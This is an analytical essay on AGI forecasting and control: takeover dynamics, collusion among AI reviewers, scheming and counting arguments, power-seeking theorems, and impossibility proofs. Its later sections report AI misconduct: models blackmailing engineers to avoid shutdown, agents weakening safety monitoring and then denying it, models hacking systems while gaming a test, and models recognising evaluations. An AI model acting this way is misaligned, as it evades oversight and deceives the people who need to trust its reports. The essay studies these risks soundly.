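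The time available matters as much as the size of the steps. Suppose developers need three months to test a system and fix what they find, and the next significant step in ability takes a year, which leaves nine months to spare. If research becomes ten times as fast, the step takes about five weeks, which is too short for the testing even though the step is no larger. Albanie answers that AI would have to do much of the safety work, and that development would have to stop if the tests couldn't keep up. So the plan also assumes that companies would be willing to stop.

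In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it put further restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, and the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop. A company can therefore halt work on one system without slowing its overall research much.

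### Ability and power

Ability is what a system can do when given a task and the means to carry it out. Power is how much it can change in the world, which also depends on its access to money, machines and people, and on who tries to stop it. An official of ordinary intelligence who can shut down a country's electricity grid has much more power than a chess program with superhuman ability.

Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, and we can't be sure it could cure ageing or build machines that rearrange matter at will. An AI might design a promising drug in an hour, but doctors would still need years to find out whether long-term use was safe. Some forecasters expect AGI soon but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later, because firms would have to reorganise, build robots and satisfy regulators.

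An argument from "AGI will be more intelligent than people" to "AGI will take control" needs further premises about what the system can access and whether anyone can resist it. A system no more able than a good accountant could have a lot of power if companies gave it their passwords and let it make payments. Running more copies of a system can also add power without making any copy more able. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together increase the effective computing power available for AI about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion copies of a present-day system for every one they can run now.

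## How many AGI systems to assume

Ten billion copies of one model could count as one system or as ten billion. Suppose a company trains a single model, runs a million copies of it and rents them to 20,000 customers, each of whom sets the copies a different job. We could count at least four things:

| What we count | Number | What the number helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1 | How many parties would have to agree to a safety rule |
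| Trained models | 1 | How many separate sets of flaws there are |
| Running copies | 1,000,000 | How much work gets done |
| Agents with separate goals | Up to 20,000 | How many sides there could be in a conflict |

The number of goals is the hardest to determine, because a copy's behaviour depends on both its training and its instructions. If training had given every copy a common goal that overrode customers' instructions, there would be one goal instead of 20,000. The thousand or more agents that Fable 5.2 directed while producing an operating system all worked on the same project, so they count as one when counted by goals.

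Someone who predicts a single AGI and someone who predicts millions may expect the same future. Their expectations differ if one thinks a single system or organisation will get so far ahead that nobody can resist it, and the other expects several rivals to keep pace with each other. Some researchers doubt that any individual system will have general ability.

### A single dominant system

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, or a democratic world republic. Any of these could contain a vast number of agents pursuing their own goals, so a world with millions of AGIs could still be a singleton.

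Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will form eventually. He points out that people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. This is weak evidence about AGI, since the trend took thousands of years and has not yet produced a world government. He also argues that a developer could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and use it to stop everyone else from catching up. In *Superintelligence*, he called a lead big enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. He expected a single project to gain one if AI went from human level to superintelligence quickly and the leading projects had not joined forces.

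A developer with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs at first, so its advantage may never have been decisive, but American leaders were also unwilling to start another war. The argument for a singleton therefore depends on a developer, or an AI acting for itself, being willing to suppress its rivals.

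*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought it could, because if an AI did its own research and could apply the results to itself at once, each improvement would quickly lead to the next. A laboratory that invents a better battery, by contrast, has to wait for somebody to build a factory before the battery makes much difference.

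To show how this would change a race, he imagined several states that already run simulated human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. One state then finds a way to make its researchers think 50% faster, 50 minutes before the others do. Those 50 minutes are about a year of research at the original speed, so the state gains an extra half-year, in which its researchers might find a couple more improvements of the same size. His point was that a lead too short to matter now could become decisive, though he didn't expect events to go this way.

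Yudkowsky also expected improvements to stay with whoever made them. If two AIs of different design each form a concept of an apple, they will store it differently, so one can't simply copy what the other has learned. He thought the same barriers would apply to changes in an AI's own code.

Yudkowsky thought the AI's rise could take weeks, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson answered that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done.

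If Yudkowsky is right, the leader's advantage should grow as AI does more of the research, and rivals should get little use out of one another's discoveries. The leader might also keep its best systems for its own research instead of selling access to them. Outsiders could easily miss these signs. Sarma and colleagues note that competition and worries about regulation may make companies reluctant to reveal how much of their research AI has automated, and that outside estimates would rely on much less reliable information.

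### Several rivals of similar strength

Hanson began his side of the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and shares nothing until it can take over most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video-conferencing, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without taking over any industry. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

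Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have succeeded, but for a different reason. He thought better computers didn't help enough with making better computers to keep the process going. Both theories predict Engelbart's failure, so the failure is only weak evidence for one over the other.

Hanson also wrote that the best competitor's lead will be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if information leaks out and competitors use common standards that help them apply it. One early form of life seems to have eliminated every other kind on Earth. The gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He expected AI developers to settle on common standards too, as makers of most technologies do after an early period of incompatible designs.

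The disagreement was about how much of intelligence comes from what Hanson called architecture, the basic design of a mind, and how much from content, the detailed knowledge it contains. A developer with a much better architecture could leap ahead, but content builds up gradually and many developers can share it. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective, but he thought even this was far too little to take over a world of billions of people. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that AI progress is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

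Both men got some things right. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI able to replace a human researcher in a field like biology without giving it the ability to learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that could only do biology to an economy that can make toasters but no other appliances. The leading models are indeed general. Hanson said that AI would have to inherit much of what humanity already knows, and developers have achieved this by training models on enormous amounts of human writing. But he also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, which is close to what developers now do.

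Improvements have also spread more easily than Yudkowsky expected. Researchers at Google published the transformer design, and rival companies built their own models on it. If Hanson is right, we should keep seeing similar designs, frequent changes of leader, and rivals that match each advance within months.

### General ability without a general system

Eric Drexler questions whether AGI has to be a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which people have access to a comprehensive set of AI services. One service might translate languages better than any human, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services on request. Together, the services could do anything an AGI could do, though none would need broad goals of its own. According to the transcript of a talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), Drexler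 avoids the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent, while he sees agents as just one kind of product.

Drexler argues that developing AI as a set of services is also the direct route to very fast progress. A developer can automate the tasks of AI research, such as designing models and running tests, without building an agent that rewrites itself. By the time anyone could build a dangerous self-improving agent, the world would probably already have superintelligent services. Those services might help people contain the agent, though Drexler accepts that they could also help someone build it.

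*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a less orderly version called patchwork AGI, in which many agents, none of them an AGI, would together be able to do any task that people routinely do. To produce a financial report, one agent could find company filings, another could extract the figures, a third could write code to analyse them, and a fourth could assign these tasks and combine the results. Shared communication standards would let such groups form easily, even when different companies had built the agents.

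Their main argument is that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so customers will choose cheaper specialists that are good enough. But the saving may shrink. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, if a task costs $1 with a general model and 25 cents with a specialist, the saving drops from 75 cents to about 19 within a year. Finding and checking a specialist would still take a person just as long, so only customers with a very large number of tasks would bother.

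Tomašev and colleagues expected a patchwork partly because most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Individual models have also improved since then, and Fable 5.2 has kept a project going for eight days. If individual models become AGIs soon, a patchwork may have little time to become one first.

A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise, because no single system would pass a test for general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest looking for clusters of agents that stay together and exchange a lot of information. The agents' collective ability might grow gradually, or rise suddenly when somebody introduced a better program for dividing up the work.

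### What a lead of three months is worth

The choice between a dominant system and several rivals depends heavily on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that a system's ability, measured by how much research it can do in a day, doubles every *d* months, and that one developer reaches every level *L* months before its nearest rival. At any moment the leader is then ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

If AI ability doubles every four months, a developer with a three-month lead has a system about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. With the same lead, the system would be 8 times as capable if ability doubled every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubled every week.

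A factor of 8 may not be enough for domination. Hanson suggested that taking over the world would require roughly the capacity of everybody in it. An AI that started with the ability of one person would have to double its capacity about 33 times to match ten billion people. A three-month lead would leave less than three days for each doubling. A company that already had the equivalent of a million workers would need only about 13 doublings, or one a week. Hanson's standard may be too high, because a developer that could disable its rivals' computers or weapons would not have to match their output.

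In late 2026, the gaps between developers were months long. In October, Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The top laboratories also seem to have short leads over one another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, though a ranking doesn't show how many months separate them.

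These figures fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, but they are weak evidence about the gaps when AGI arrives. They exclude unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model that generated the Navier–Stokes proof. They also come from a period in which the leaders sell access to most of their best models, so competitors can study those models and train their own systems on the answers (distillation). A leader that kept its best model to itself would make both much harder.

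We also don't know how the gap between the leading developer and its followers will change if research speeds up. If every developer has AI researchers of similar quality, followers will catch up faster too. A lead of three months might shrink to three weeks while the time it takes for capability to double shrinks from four months to four weeks, and the leader's systems would still be only 1.7 times as capable as its followers'. But if only the leader has such researchers for the first three months, and they cut its doubling time to one month, its systems will become eight times as capable before a rival gets researchers of the same quality. We can't tell from today's gap which of these will happen, because people still do much of the research at every company.

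### Independent failures and shared flaws

Suppose there are 100 AGIs, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure, such as escaping its developer's control. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the 100 systems are identical copies that always fail in the same circumstances, the chance of any failure is 1%, but if one fails, all 100 do. The average number of failures is one in both cases.

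Which situation is more dangerous depends on how many failures people can survive. If a single escaped AGI could destroy civilisation, 100 independent systems would be 63 times as dangerous as 100 copies. But if it took at least ten escaped systems at once to cause disaster, the copies would be more dangerous, because the chance of ten or more failures is still 1% with copies and less than one in ten million with independent systems. Anyone who says that many AGIs would be safer or more dangerous than one is therefore assuming something about how much damage one AGI could do.

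Real systems would be somewhere between these extremes. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so models from different companies can share flaws. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that defeated the safeguards of small, freely available models. The same strings often worked on commercial models from OpenAI and Google, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suggested that the strings worked especially well on OpenAI's models because one of the small models had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If so, the distillation that helps rivals keep up with a leader also makes their systems more likely to fail together.

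Tomašev and colleagues propose a safety plan with several layers of defence, including market rules, standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. They say the layers would provide robust protection if they tend not to fail for the same reasons. If four layers fail independently and each misses 10% of dangerous behaviour, together they miss only one case in 10,000. They could miss far more if the monitoring software and the agents it watches come from the same base model.

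### Would many systems keep one another in check?

Some people find a world of many AGIs reassuring because the systems could inspect one another's work and report problems. Suppose ten AIs review a plan with a hidden danger, and each has a 50% chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is about 0.1%. If they are copies with the same information, the chance could be close to 50%.

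Drexler argues that collusion among superintelligent advisers would be easy to disrupt. A developer could train the reviewers differently, give them different information and reward any that exposed a fault, so a conspiracy would fail as soon as one of them defected. This is a good argument for building varied systems, but companies may not want to pay for them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one model may work together more smoothly because their aims are less likely to conflict, which appeals to businesses but undermines independent review. They also warn that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive to run, so careful agents could lose customers to careless ones.

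Agents can also collude without conspiring. Tomašev and colleagues note that economists have found pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating, so an investigator would find no secret agreement in their messages. AGIs that regularly reviewed one another's work might similarly learn that a reviewer who reports few faults gets fewer of its own reported. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns in transactions and requiring agents to put up a deposit that they lose if they cause harm. They think a market of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe and tax transactions more easily than they can interpret the inner workings of one machine.

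Even AIs that kept one another in check might not protect people. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that no AI would get far ahead of the others than that AIs as a group would not get far ahead of humans. AIs could trade discoveries among themselves that would be of little use to a biological brain. Humans would be like "a country that no one can invest in", and AIs that didn't care about humans could all gain by agreeing to cut them out. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves. Taking everything from humans would threaten those institutions, because any AI might wonder if it would be next.

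History gives Hanson's reply only limited support. European settlers in North America respected one another's property rights while taking land from the people who already lived there, and the settlers' own rights survived. Their institutions protected those who had the power to defend their place in them. Hanson's argument would be stronger if humans and AIs held property under the same rules and their holdings were too mixed to separate easily.

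People could also lose control of decisions without the AIs agreeing on anything. Suppose an AGI can set prices and approve loans faster and more accurately than a bank's staff. A bank that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't, so each bank has a reason to hand over more decisions, even if all the bankers would prefer to keep them. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents could take so many actions that human checking would become impractical. They also describe a patchwork of people and AIs in which the AI agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow tasks, such as manual work. Each bank might still be able to switch off its own AGI, but it would go out of business if it did so alone.

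## Whether to assume AGI can be controlled

A bank that could switch off its AGI only by going out of business would have a working switch that it couldn't afford to use. It would be worse off if the switch didn't work, or if nobody could tell when to use it. People make three different claims about whether developers can avoid this, and each needs a different kind of support:

| Claim | What would support it |
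|---|---|
| Control is impossible in principle | A proof that covers every AGI people might want to build |
| Control fails by default | Evidence that ordinary training usually produces systems that resist direction or correction |
| Control is achievable with effort | Methods that keep working as systems become more capable, and developers who use them |

Control of AGI could fail by default and still be achievable. Most ways of piling up steel would not hold a lorry, but engineers build bridges that do. The claim that control is impossible needs the strongest support, because if it were true, developers would have nothing to try.

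### Proofs of impossibility

The best-known argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't work out. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, imagine that people have managed to write perfect rules against harming anyone. To apply the rules, a containment program would have to predict whether a given AI will do harm. The proof that no program can always do this builds on Turing's result about predicting whether a program will stop:

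1. Assume there is a checker that takes any program and its input and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
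5. This would work for every T and I, which Turing showed to be impossible, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program whatever, and conclude that nobody could write a program to contain it.

The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that works for every possible program. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. If one checker always answers "harmful" and another always answers "harmless", both are useless, but one of them is right about any given program, and people can often find out which by studying how the program works. For example, we can prove that a program that adds two numbers and stops will never launch a missile.

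The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer. Such a checker could approve only the programs it proves safe and reject all others, including many harmless ones. Stopping a program doesn't require predicting its behavior either. A timer can cut off any program after an hour, whether or not it would have stopped by itself.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem and conclude that developers should build AIs from parts already known to be safe, instead of checking arbitrary AIs afterwards. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so someone could in principle test it on every input, but there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs of 1,000 characters (at eight bits each), too many to test in practice. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a judge,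 a program that examines each output and replaces it with a harmless one if necessary.

The judge guarantees only that each output passes its own test. If the network runs in a loop, as agents do, it may never stop, and a series of acceptable outputs may be unacceptable as a whole. Limiting the number of steps ensures that the network stops. But somebody still has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty.

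Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal checking works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They say a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as input to help with epidemics or climate change. Computability theory doesn't establish this claim about which machines would be useful. An AGI that designed vaccines for people to test could be very useful without running a laboratory. Alfonseca and colleagues are right, though, that formal checking is far from covering systems like today's. Developers do not assemble language models from proven parts, and nobody has a precise definition of harm.

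Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He argues that having another AGI supervise doesn't help, because someone would have to verify that AGI too. He grants that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. They could also forbid any change without a proof that it preserves safety. He regards such restrictions as sacrifices, and thinks that only a system that has stopped changing what it does, and so is no longer general, can stay certified. But an accountant is generally intelligent even though she can't rewrite her own brain. If AGI means matching skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, a system might qualify without unlimited freedom to change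 itself.

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a wider case, using several arguments rather than one theorem. Yampolskiy notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs, but he cites a consensus among researchers that nobody could confine a powerful AI permanently. The philosopher David Chalmers gave one reason, that a system from which no information ever escaped would be pointless. Yampolskiy adds that people can't fully predict or verify what a more intelligent system will do, and he offers the paradox that an AI ordered to disobey can't comply, whatever it does.

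The paradox shows that no machine can obey every conceivable order. But we don't say a lift is out of control because it can't go up and down at once. Yampolskiy's other points are arguments against perfect control, while people ordinarily ask for reliable control. How reliable it must be depends on how much harm one failure could do, so his case matters most for systems that could do irreversible damage.

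### Counting the goals an AI might have

The claim that control fails by default usually starts from the fact that developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He puts the probability at about 25% if developers use standard methods and long, varied tasks to train a goal-directed AI that is somewhat above human level and understands its own situation. This isn't the probability of catastrophe, since a scheming AI might never get a chance to gain power.

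The counting argument for scheming considers an AI that developers reward for collecting gold coins during training. An AI that wants gold coins will do well, as will one that wants the reward itself, but these are quite specific goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness, will also collect the coins if it expects good performance now to bring it power later. There are far more goals of this second sort, so if training picked at random among the goals that earn a high reward, it would almost always produce a schemer.

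Carlsmith does not trust the argument in this strict form. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet factories make cars because they don't arrange parts at random. He imagines there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of training could halve the number of candidates, 100 steps would cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. He is persuaded more by a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is unprincipled and informal.

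Belrose and Pope (2024) answer in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two numbers with up to four digits. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from all those fitting the 992 examples would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. By the counting argument, the network should have got almost all new problems wrong, but it generalised to them.

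Networks can represent the bad functions. Researchers showed this by deliberately training networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training did not produce these bad networks, even though they were often close to the good ones it does produce.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which treats all possible goals as equally likely when nothing in training makes them so. They also think an AI is unlikely to have a separate part that holds its goal, which training could set to paperclips or staples. In their view, attributing a goal to a system is a way of summarising its behaviour, so we should look at the behaviour in the training data. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

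Readers commenting on the essay replied that it should count the network's internal settings, which training adjusts, instead of the functions those settings implement. Many different settings can implement the same simple function. The effect is easiest to see with computer programs. Storing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, while a program that adds might take 1,000. Among all programs 20,000 bits long, those that store the sums have 6,000 bits left to vary, and those that add have 19,000. The adding programs therefore outnumber the storing ones by about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ to 1, so a count of programs correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

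This reply shows that counting can be a valid way to reason in general, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about scheming. A schemer's goal could be very short to write down, which would favour schemers. But a schemer also has to work out that behaving well now will help it achieve its goal later, and watch for an opportunity to pursue that goal. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning is greater than the advantage of a shorter goal. Nobody knows how to do the count for a real network.

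Another reply is that success on new problems is little evidence of honesty. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new ones, but a capable schemer would answer them correctly for its own reasons. The likelihood ratio between a schemer and an honest system is therefore close to 1.

There is some evidence that training can select a goal as well as a skill. One commenter describes a game-playing AI that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on the right. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the AI learned to go for the coin, even though countless stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes. But the AI was not aware that it was in training, so it could not have schemed.

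I find no support in the strict counting argument for a high probability of scheming, but its failure does not support 0.1% either.

Without the argument, a person has to rely on other evidence about training. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. They say, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Someone who is 90% sure that Belrose and Pope are right to put the probability of scheming at 0.1%, and who would otherwise accept Carlsmith's 25%, should put it at about 2.6%.

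### What the power-seeking theorems prove

An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to scheme only if power would help it get paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same means, such as money or staying switched on, would serve a wide range of final goals. Alex Turner, who later warned against assuming that trained systems want reward, tried to formalize this idea mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and always acts to get the most reward.

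Suppose an agent must either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in any of three places. The four possible end states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the agent cares only about the long run. Entering the room is best in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards to the states, so 75% of the assignments favour avoiding shutdown. That share would rise to 99% if the room had 99 places.

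The theorems make this general. They define the power of a state *s* as:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the state, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from there onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner describes power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. Under a further condition about which states the agent can reach, the same holds for which action is best.

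*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows AI is likely to disempower humanity. An argument for that conclusion has to show not only that power would be useful to AIs, but that they would pursue it however much that harmed humans. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, Thorstad writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems don't show that AIs would go that far, because an agent that wanted to save the whales would also count as seeking power if it put itself in a better position to save them.

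In his most striking objection, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, Dreamland contains the best state in 75% of the reward assignments, so by the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to leave us alone. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all nine states as equivalent to being switched off, then we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states, which the original argument relied on. As with the factory's cubes, the conclusion depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

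Thorstad also questions what the rearrangements have to do with real agents. He gives the example of his own preference for helping an old lady across the road over robbing her. Swapping the values he assigns to the two outcomes would produce a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would produce many more bad rearrangements. But the existence of these rearrangements doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't form his values by shuffling them. For an AI, the relevant question is how training forms its values, which the theorems don't address.

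Thorstad reports work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that modest constraints on what AIs might desire leave few instrumentally convergent goals. Gallow does find that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering humans could close options, for example by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with.

The idea of convergence survives in a weaker form. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers several definitions of power and shows that each makes power a convergent goal, to different degrees. It also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so we often can't predict what an agent will choose just from knowing that power is useful. The results should predict behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because control over everything would help with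 almost any ambitious goal, while a slightly larger budget may not be worth the trouble of getting it. The danger therefore depends on the opportunities people give an AI as well as on its goals.

### The case from design and selection

Developers choose an AI's training data, test the result, correct what they dislike and decide whether to release it, so the AIs they release are not a random draw from the space of possible minds. If 20% of newly trained models had seriously bad goals, and testing rejected 90% of those and 10% of the others, only about 2.7% of the models that passed would have such goals. Further independent tests would reduce that figure again.

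This depends on the tests distinguishing good models from bad ones. If bad models behaved well during testing, so that the tests rejected only 10% of them, the same rate as for good models, the share of bad models among those that passed would still be 20%. Repeated correction could even make matters worse by teaching models to pass the tests.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, gives further reasons to doubt that control fails by default. She argues that "goal-directed" covers many kinds of system. A machine could tidy a house through a huge number of simple reactions, without tending to seek new ways of making houses tidy. Businesses might prefer such machines, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. There may be pressure towards more single-minded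 systems, but its strength is finite, and nobody has measured how strong it would have to be to cause a disaster.

Grace also argues that an AI's values need not match ours exactly. People's values differ, and most of us don't consider that a catastrophe. Some writers call human values fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose out of a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, it may get close enough.

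The comparison with image generators has two weaknesses. We can see immediately that a face has no nose, but a mistaken value may show only in a situation that nobody tested. Errors also add up when a system acts instead of drawing. A generator that spoiled one picture in 10,000 would be excellent, but an AGI with the same error rate that made a million decisions a day would get 100 of them wrong.

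Other parts of Grace's case have held up to different degrees. She thought demand might be mostly for systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, but companies now sell agents that work on their own for days. She also pointed out that only long-term goals give an AI much reason to take over. A player who cares about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time acquiring resources to play better. Likewise, an agent could work on an operating system for eight days without having any goals for what happens afterward.

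### What current models do

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that language models understand goals too well to pursue them so crudely. But what a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it does. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

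*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this. The main test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Anthropic first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

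The most efficient training, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, was quite different from the test. It matched the results of 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate rose to 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of them targeted the test.

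These results count against the view that training can teach only the behaviour it directly rewards. They also show that one good score can be misleading. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in situations very different from the test far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

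In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey said that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, which compared many methods and found that some carried over much better than others. Together they suggest that training can have wide effects but that developers can't count on them.

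Automation may help developers search for better methods. Anthropic had Claude train models by itself to reduce common failures such as deception and flattery. The German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* reports that results improved on the benchmarks for all ten failures, with no loss of general ability. It adds that this doesn't show the models would behave better outside those benchmarks.

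In October 2026, the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it inferred its developers wanted. This isn't scheming in Carlsmith's sense, since the model did not appear to seek power. But Apollo warned that the same reasoning could protect a bad goal from correction, so there is now an example of one part of the scenario Carlsmith described in 2023.

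Failures have also occurred outside tests. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Later that month OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. We can't calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many failures nobody noticed.

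People often disagree about what caused an AI system to misbehave. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, blamed hacking by Claude on a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The cause matters for deciding what to repair, but it matters less for judging whether people are in control, because a system that breaks into computers after somebody set it up badly is still acting outside their control.

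### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Alfonseca and colleagues note that we run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, yet remain confident that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical kind of safety would extend to superintelligence. We can infer the safety of future systems from that of present ones only if the two are alike in the relevant ways, and a more capable system could differ in several.

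An AGI may recognise when it is being tested. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but it had realised it was being tested. A perfect score is evidence about a system's real work if the system can't tell tests from real work, but if it can, the score may show only how it behaves when it thinks people are checking. Researchers discovered the problem in this case by studying the model's internal workings, so it is possible to notice when test scores stop being reliable evidence about real work.

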